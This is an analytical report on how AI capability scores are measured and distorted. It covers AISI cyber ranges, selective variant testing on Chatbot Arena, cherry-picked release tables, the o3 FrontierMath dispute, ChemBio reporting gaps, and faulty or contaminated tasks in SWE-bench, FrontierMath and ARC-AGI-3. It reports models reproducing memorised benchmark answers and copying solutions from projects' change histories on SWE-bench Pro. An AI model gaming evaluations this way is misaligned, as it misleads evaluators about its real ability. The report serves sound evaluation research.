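By July, The Last Ones could no longer separate the leading models well. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it on average. That month, AISI also measured progress as a delay between models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models with downloadable weights performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI based this estimate on the ranges and on 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, a subset that let it include older results. It treated the ranges as weaker evidence because there are so few. Measuring the delay doesn't require estimates of human working time, but it can't show how fast the closed models are improving.

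AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

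Sampling error is a minor problem here. One model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, so even three failures in three runs by another would be a significant difference. A set-up mistake matters more. It gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and extra runs can't correct it because it affects all of them. The cyber range was therefore easier than its design suggests, though the comparison between models still holds if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage.

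Frontier scores on Zero Energy jumped from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how quickly capability improved. The two successful models still differ in cost and time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* gives median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours.

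These results make it less likely that a long pause followed the spring's jump, but they don't provide a new doubling time, because the ranges are not part of the time-horizon series. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that, according to AISI, progress in 2026 had exceeded its forecasts even though AISI kept raising them.

### What AISI controlled and what it needed from developers

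AISI chose the tasks, the token limits and the agent software, and applied them to rival companies' models, so no developer could improve its place in the series by selecting favourable benchmarks. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check the human working times. They can't refit the 8-month trend either, because the *Trends Report* doesn't name the models in its charts.

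AISI still depends on developers for access to models. It tests them through the companies' interfaces, sometimes before release and with different safeguards from the public version, and often can't fine-tune them. It got the 6 in 10 result only because it received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first report. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. The median run takes 15 hours, so AISI could complete many runs in those four days only by doing them in parallel. The published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

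Gaps can also appear because testing pauses, even when AISI has access to the models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in its own testing, which it reported in August, and was able to resume most evaluation work around 1 October. If AISI plots models by release date, it can fill such a gap by testing the models later, provided the developers keep them available.

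## Which scores developers publish: Chatbot Arena and release tables

Unlike AISI, which publishes results for models that other organisations built, a developer announcing a new model reports on its own product. It can test many versions under many settings before choosing which scores to publish, and readers usually learn nothing about the rest. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, is a partial exception because outside researchers counted some of the unpublished attempts.

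A visitor to Arena types in a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Excluding ties, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

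### Private tests before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model at once under anonymous names and leave the weaker scores unpublished. In a sample of contests collected in early 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard.

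Many of these researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the operators that its models appeared too rarely. Cohere also entered its own private variants, but only to measure what a developer gains by doing so.

### How much the best of N gains by luck

Suppose that a developer enters N variants that are all equally good, and that each score has its own random error. The probability that every score lies less than x standard errors above the true value is

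P(best score < x) = Φ(x)^N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a single score does. For 27 variants this reaches one half at x = 1.95, and the average of the best score is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard errors above the truth. For 10 variants the average is 1.5.

How many Arena points this amounts to depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes between two equal models, the standard error of the win share is 1.6 percentage points, or 11 Arena points. The figures below assume evenly matched opponents of known strength and no ties.

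| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best (standard errors) | After 1,000 votes each (points) | After 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Ordinary error bars don't correct for picking the best of several variants. A single variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring so high by luck that its whole 95% interval lies above its true value. If a developer tests 27 variants and publishes only the best score, that chance rises to about 50% for the published score.

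In its reply, Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points in the variants' scores, respectively. Arena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. That is a good reason to disregard the size of the simulated gain, but any spread produces some gain.

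Cohere and Arena also interpret the same experiment differently. Cohere entered one model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Arena is right, since two identical models with errors of this size would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise. Cohere then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If voters liked both versions equally, a gap that wide would arise only about 3% of the time, so they probably did prefer one to the other.

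### When the variants really differ

Real differences between variants raise the published score further, but they also make more of the gain genuine. Let σ be the standard error of a score, τ the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths, and e the multiplier from the second column of the table. On average,

best score − average strength = e × √(σ² + τ²)

and the fraction of this lead that is luck is σ²/(σ² + τ²). With 27 variants and both σ and τ at 11 points, the winner scores 31 points above the family's average, and half of that is luck. If τ is 22 points, the lead grows to 49 points but the lucky part shrinks to 10.

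Arena is therefore partly right to argue that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. However, a rival that enters a single variant has no chance of the same gain, even if its models are just as good on average. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an earlier reply in which Arena's operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. He found this disappointing because it did not address a developer's freedom to enter dozens of variants and release whichever scores highest.

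A model can also score higher with Arena's voters without being a better model. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. They then added the version that Meta had released for download. Until then, the leaderboard showed a score for a different model from the one most people could use.

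Private testing can especially distort a frontier series, because such a series consists of record scores. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that one company could top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. If developers test more variants with each generation, the record rises even when the average variant doesn't improve. At 1,000 votes, luck alone adds 22 points when a developer goes from 1 variant to 27.

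### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Developers also receive a real user's prompt from every contest their models enter. Cohere increased its share of Arena's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three variants instead of one. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of contests, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

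Arena disputed the paper's data shares and put open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about categories, because the paper counts open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open-source models (8.9%) separately, and together they make up 38.6%. Arena also said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

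Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in their share of Arena training data, to measure how much that data helps. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat a comparison model 23.5% of the time. The win rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and to 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data didn't improve their results there.

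Arena pointed out that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the same as Arena, and the experiment can't show how many Arena points the data would add. But 7.3% of the prompts on the live site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Developers with many recent prompts can therefore prepare for the next month's test, and some of the rise in Arena scores over the years may come from this preparation.

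The operators also stop showing old models to voters, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. The researchers counted 205 models that almost never appeared any more, though the official list of retired models had only 47. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, and mathematics and programming became more common, but a retired model keeps a score based mostly on the older prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the final ranking changed when the researchers retired one model halfway through, just as the second kind of task became the more common one.

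### Arena's rules since then

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test multiple variants before release, with no limit beyond the system's capacity. Arena sends the results to the developer privately and removes the variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena has done neither.

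If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to apply this label only to developers testing more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep it until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every model tested this way but has no specific vote threshold.

Fresh votes help because luck in the first round doesn't affect them. The excess would vanish at once if Arena counted only fresh votes, but it fades gradually if Arena pools them with the old ones. Arena's statement that the effect shrinks as votes accumulate suggests that it pools them. In that case, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 from private testing would reduce the expected excess for the best of 27 from 13 points to 8. However, the press tends to report a record on launch day, when the excess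 is largest.

Arena now also publishes a list of retired models and shows, beside each rank, the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The rules of LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, gave higher-scoring models a greater chance of appearing. In the April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), all public models usually have the same chance, apart from some adjustments. That version also lets a developer list a score shortly before release if it confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the models differ. This rule directly addresses the confusion over Llama 4, but it doesn't limit how many variants a developer may try first.

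### Hidden variants on a fixed benchmark

On Arena, different variants receive different votes, so their errors are nearly independent. On a fixed benchmark all the variants answer the same questions, and an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores together. Choosing the best variant exploits only the part of the error that the variants don't share. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess becomes

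expected excess = e × √(1 − ρ) standard errors

For 27 variants, this gives 1.5 standard errors at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.6 at a correlation of 0.90. Both correlations come from one family of models that Yang and Chen (2026) examined in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* The variants mostly got the same questions right, so the correlation across all questions was 0.90. But the leaderboard score was the unweighted average of two benchmarks, with 14,042 and 1,319 questions. The smaller benchmark produced 91% of the noise in that average, and the variants agreed much less on it, which lowered the correlation between their leaderboard scores to 0.46.

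An outsider knows neither the number of hidden variants nor their correlation. Yang and Chen therefore asked how many hidden variants would make a published lead statistically insignificant. Under their assumptions, 27 correlated variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six benchmarks. The leaderboard is so crowded that selection is a minor problem compared with sampling error. In 391 of the pairs, the lead was not significant even without hidden variants. One of the other three leads would lose significance if the developer had tried three or more hidden variants.

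### What a release table leaves out

Developers usually publish a table of benchmark scores with a new model, and they can choose which benchmarks to include as well as which variants. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of selective reporting among the flaws of AI evaluation but does not measure it.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective publication could inflate reported gains. A developer tests a new model on 20 benchmarks of 500 tasks each. The model is exactly as good as its predecessor, and both score near 80%, so the differences between their scores are noise, with a standard error of 2.5 points on each benchmark. If the developer publishes only the eight most favourable results, they will show an average gain of about 2.3 points, and there is an 87% chance that all eight will be gains. A reader who saw only eight gains would find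 it hard to believe that the model had not improved.

Yet a missing benchmark is not in itself a sign of manipulation. The benchmark may be saturated or expensive to run, or the model may have scored poorly. Long tasks can be especially expensive: a successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost hundreds of dollars. But if the previous model scored 60% on a cheap multiple-choice test and the new table omits it, neither saturation nor cost is a convincing explanation. The best check is for somebody else to run the test.

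Similarly, a developer may have added new benchmarks to a table because they are harder or because its model does well on them. Even an honest comparison with rivals can mislead if the benchmark's makers picked their questions by testing particular models. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve half of all tasks. If the benchmark includes only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the models will score 100% and 0%.

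Developers can also publish a vague statement instead of a number, as Anthropic did when it omitted its estimate of just below 2 from the public version of its August 2026 risk report.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A well-known dispute over a published score began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI said no other model had exceeded 2%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%.

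The 15-point difference is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI's result seems to have covered an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch's covered 290, which makes the gap about four standard errors. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computation per problem, or an easier selection of problems. OpenAI had said in December that it got its figure using a great deal of computation, and the model it later released was not the one it had tested. Its claim could therefore be accurate but a poor guide to the product's performance. The comparison with rivals was also uneven, because their 2% was not measured in a similar setting.

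OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and later conceded that it should have been more open. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it withheld some of them for independent checks. OpenAI's access gave readers a reason to doubt both scores, but it doesn't explain the gap between them, since OpenAI had it for both versions of o3.

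The measured rate of progress depends on the score chosen. Scores rose from 2% to 25% within weeks if the December figure is used, but from 2% to 10% in about five months if only released models are counted. Epoch has since corrected the problem set, so neither figure is directly comparable with recent ones.

### Do reported benchmarks flatter the models?

If developers favour benchmarks on which their models do well, those benchmarks should make the models look more capable than other benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues tested this with the statistical method behind Epoch's capabilities index. They counted a benchmark as "optimised for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. Of the 41 benchmarks on their list, 26 qualified.

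The benchmarks that developers did not report tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. They then compared the 9 that developers had reported with 10 that developers had not. They estimated every model's ability separately from each group, placing one benchmark in both groups to link the scales. They repeated the analysis with each benchmark in turn as the link.

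On average, the models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is two to three months of progress at the paper's overall rate of 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers randomly divided the benchmarks 100 times for each link and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the advantage was not statistically significant.

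This is the most direct evidence that published tables don't greatly exaggerate what models can do. An advantage worth a year of progress would almost certainly have shown up, though a smaller one might not have. By a rough calculation from the p-values, a gap had to be about four to six months of progress to be statistically significant, so the observed gap of two to three months, though not significant, could well be real.

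The design also misses some kinds of selection. It labels whole benchmarks rather than individual scores, so if one company publishes its result on a benchmark and another hides a bad one, the benchmark still counts as reported for both. An average over all models could also hide heavy selection by one developer. Ho and colleagues had avoided models tuned for a particular benchmark when they collected their data, which is sensible for a general index but removes some of the cases this analysis was meant to detect. Two of the paper's five authors work at Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers.

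The advantage would affect the measured rate of progress only if it grew over time, which the test doesn't examine. Epoch's later work provides weak evidence that it did. Only one of its four measures showed no acceleration, and that measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark no developer had reported. Developers had reported all three benchmarks in the mathematics index, which did accelerate. This is a single exception with a short record, but it would be worth fitting separate trends to the reported and unreported benchmarks.

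### Gaps in chemical and biological testing

Developers have a different incentive with safety tests, because a high score on a dangerous skill can oblige them to add safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how completely three developers described their tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies STREAM, a checklist of what outside experts need to know to judge such results, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

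Two analysts rated most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the ratings became final. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and 8 of those were fully met. Individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or a description of a specific result that would have overturned its conclusions. All three reports predate the checklist. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reports were probably less detailed.

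Some omissions changed what the scores seemed to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

In the o3 report, the choice of question format concealed progress on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. When OpenAI asked for a single correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder format in which a model must identify every correct answer, and there o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A series built from the single-answer scores would show no change between the two models in a skill that matters for biological risk.

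## Benchmarks that changed or were withdrawn: SWE-bench, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Even if developers published every score, a series would be comparable only while the benchmark stayed the same. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and later withdrew its recommendation of the test's successor. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

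### What SWE-bench Verified tests

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve it. The grader runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so they check whether the model's change resolves the issue. Tests in the second set passed both times, so they check whether the change breaks anything else.

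Many tasks in the original SWE-bench (2023) were unfair. In one, a hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's authors and 93 programmers to screen 1,699 tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three programmers rated each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to exclude it. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and nearly all the rest went into SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks.

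GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one, so a series that switched versions would have shown the score doubling with no change in the model. The two scores also allow a rough check of the screening. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, GPT-4o should have scored about 50% on the remainder. Its score of 33.2% implies that it could pass about 8% of the discarded tasks, which fits OpenAI's view that the filter was probably too strict.

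### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

A year later the record was 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. For example, one test imported a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.

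The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If a fraction f of the tasks is impossible, then

measured score = (1 − f) × score on the valid tasks

If 16% of the tasks were invalid (f = 0.16), no model could score more than about 84%. A model at 80.9% would already solve 97% of the valid tasks, so the slowdown would come almost entirely from the benchmark.

Later scores exceeded this ceiling. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September 2026, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the independent evaluation company Vals AI. That leaves 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. Some of these tasks may have been very difficult but not impossible, since OpenAI's audit could include a task even if o3 had solved it on some attempts. Stronger models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers named a function, or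 they may remember the answer.

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't mentioned in the task, and the model's reasoning correctly identified the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

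This is convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published examples of contaminated tasks but not a count. The 31 suspicious tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the record rose in six months. But earlier record-holders may have memorized some of the same answers, so we can't just subtract one figure from the other.

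Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI solutions that had passed the automatic grader and would have rejected many of them. Removing overly strict tests would make the benchmark fairer to the models, but a high score would still overstate how much usable code they write.

### The replacement fails too

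In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and makes 731 of them public. The highest score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

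*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts also include tasks with tests that were too lenient. Without these tasks, the counts fall to roughly 23 and 25%, which is closer to the separate audit's result.

If the remaining broken tasks had all been impossible, no model could have scored above about 77%, so the best model must have passed at least two dozen of them. Copying may have helped, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories. The rise from 23 to 80% therefore combines real improvement with copying and lucky guesses, in unknown proportions.

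In September, Scale released a second version of its SWE-bench Pro benchmark with 642 validated public tasks, according to the software company Morph. Morph also lists three figures cited as the best score on the first version: 51.5% on the private tasks, 61.5% on the public tasks with Scale's own harness, and 89.9% reported by a developer.

### OpenAI as author, auditor and competitor

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified, competed on it, audited it and then told other developers to stop using it. The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's own model, o3, had trouble with. Removing faulty tasks found this way helps o3, and any model that fails on the same tasks, more than a rival that fails on different ones. A developer can also choose when to look for faults, and has more reason to look when its scores have stopped rising.

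On the other hand, OpenAI ran a leading model 64 times on every task and paid six engineers to review each failure, which few other organisations could have done. It also reported contamination in its own model and withdrew its advice within five months. Most importantly, the tasks are public, so outsiders can check OpenAI's examples.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that looks for faults in each task, its tests and its software environment. Without web access, the agent flagged both tasks that OpenAI had used as its main examples. Human reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 serious faults that it reported in SWE-bench Verified. These findings support OpenAI's diagnosis but not its exact percentage. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and cites its own earlier estimate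 that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors.

### FrontierMath's corrected problems

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath and continued using it. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second edition on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new edition corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43, 12 of them corrected.

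Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor blog, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one.

The corrections can barely explain an increase of that size. Epoch scores models on all but two public problems, which leaves 48 problems in the old edition and 41 in the new one. A score of 35% on the old edition means 17 correct answers. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty problem and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. Chance or a change in settings probably contributed. The standard error of a score near 70% on 41 problems is 7 points.

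By the same reasoning, the revision could have caused less than half of the long-run rise on Tier 4. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the old edition, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports 98% for that model. Under the most favourable assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored 51% on the new edition, so the revision can account for at most 32 of the 79 points between the two models.

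Smaller repairs can also distort a trend. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem in November 2025 and reran a selection of recent, high-scoring models. Two months later it corrected the statement of one problem and reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. Rerunning only some models saves money, and most weak models would probably have failed anyway. But any that would have gained from the changes keep their lower scores, which makes later progress look slightly faster.

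### Two harnesses on one day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goal a model must work out without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Under its Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and decides which notes to keep as it plays. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

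At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Across all six reasoning settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where the 99.9% came from a setting below the maximum. The benchmark is therefore saturated with the Provider Adapter but still separates good runs from bad ones with the Standard harness.

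In July, OpenAI had argued for a change. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning, so a test without it underestimates how well the model performs for customers. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairer comparison between companies, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it.

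Either harness is a reasonable choice, but a series must not mix them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the other harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large for models released within months of each other.

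Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the project got that score with Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If that result holds up, the right harness alone can raise an older model's score to Astra's level. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both of its harnesses, so readers can follow each as a separate series.

### Joining an old edition to a new one

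To connect two editions of a benchmark, evaluators run several models on both and measure how far the scores move. With m models, the estimated shift is the average difference between new and old scores, and

standard error of the shift = s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of those differences. In the following invented example, a new model appears every three months. The evaluators revise the benchmark after model D and test model E only on the new edition.

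| Model | Month | Old edition (%) | New edition (%) | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 53 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 46 | 64 | 18 |
| C | 6 | 52 | 66 | 14 |
| D | 9 | 58 | 73 | 15 |
| E | 12 | not run | 79 | unknown |

Without the reruns, an analyst would see scores rise by 6 points a quarter and then jump by 21, from 58 to 79. Subtracting the average shift of 15 points puts E at about 64 on the old scale, so progress has continued at 6 points a quarter. If three more models followed at the same pace, a line fitted to all eight unconverted scores would rise by 35 points a year, although the true rate is 24.

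The shift itself has a standard error of 1.1 points here. If E's score has a sampling error of 2 points, the converted score has a combined standard error of 2.3. Rerunning more old models reduces the error in the shift, but testing more new models doesn't, because all later scores share that error. With only one rerun, the result would depend heavily on the choice of model. With model A alone, progress would seem to have sped up to 8 points in the last quarter, and with model B alone, it would seem to have slowed to 3.

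A constant shift is also only an approximation, because a model at 90% can't gain 15 points and a model that solves almost nothing gains little from corrected tasks. Analysts often convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, before averaging the shift. In the example, this puts E at 67 on the old scale instead of 64, a difference larger than the standard error of the shift. The problem is worst for new models that score higher than any model run on both editions, because the analyst has to extrapolate.

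Avoiding the conversion is safer where possible. D and E both have scores on the new edition, so we can calculate the 6-point difference between them without estimating the shift. Conversion is necessary only for models that nobody can run any more, a problem METR also had when it revised its task suite.

### How common saturation and faults are

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its estimated standard error. Calling this ratio R, they calculated

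saturation index = e^(−R²)

which is 1 when the top five models are level and approaches 0 as they spread out. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on the researchers' decision to use the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, when calculating the standard error. They did this to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 400 questions, a top score of 90% and a fifth-highest score of 88%, the index is 0.96 with the square root but 0.44, which they would call moderate, with the actual number. When they used the actual number in a sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking remained much the same. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so it can't distinguish a solved benchmark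 from one on which all the leading models are stuck at 10%.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, although many people expect secret test questions to keep a benchmark useful for longer. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to establish whether secrecy helps. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%. Secrecy can still prevent contamination, even if models eventually learn to solve the tasks without having seen the questions.

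Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Faulty tasks are also common outside programming. Wang and colleagues ran their agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including those that five AI companies cited in recent releases. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%, where grading is often more complicated. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major faults and fully agreed with 73% and at least partly with 91%, so the 25.7% includes some false alarms. The agent also misses faults, and fully identified only 14 of 21 that the maintainers of another benchmark had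 fixed independently.

When the researchers removed the flagged tasks, average scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% and some models changed rank. Any method that looks for faults in failed attempts should produce some of this rise, because it is more likely to remove tasks that models fail.

### When to retire a benchmark

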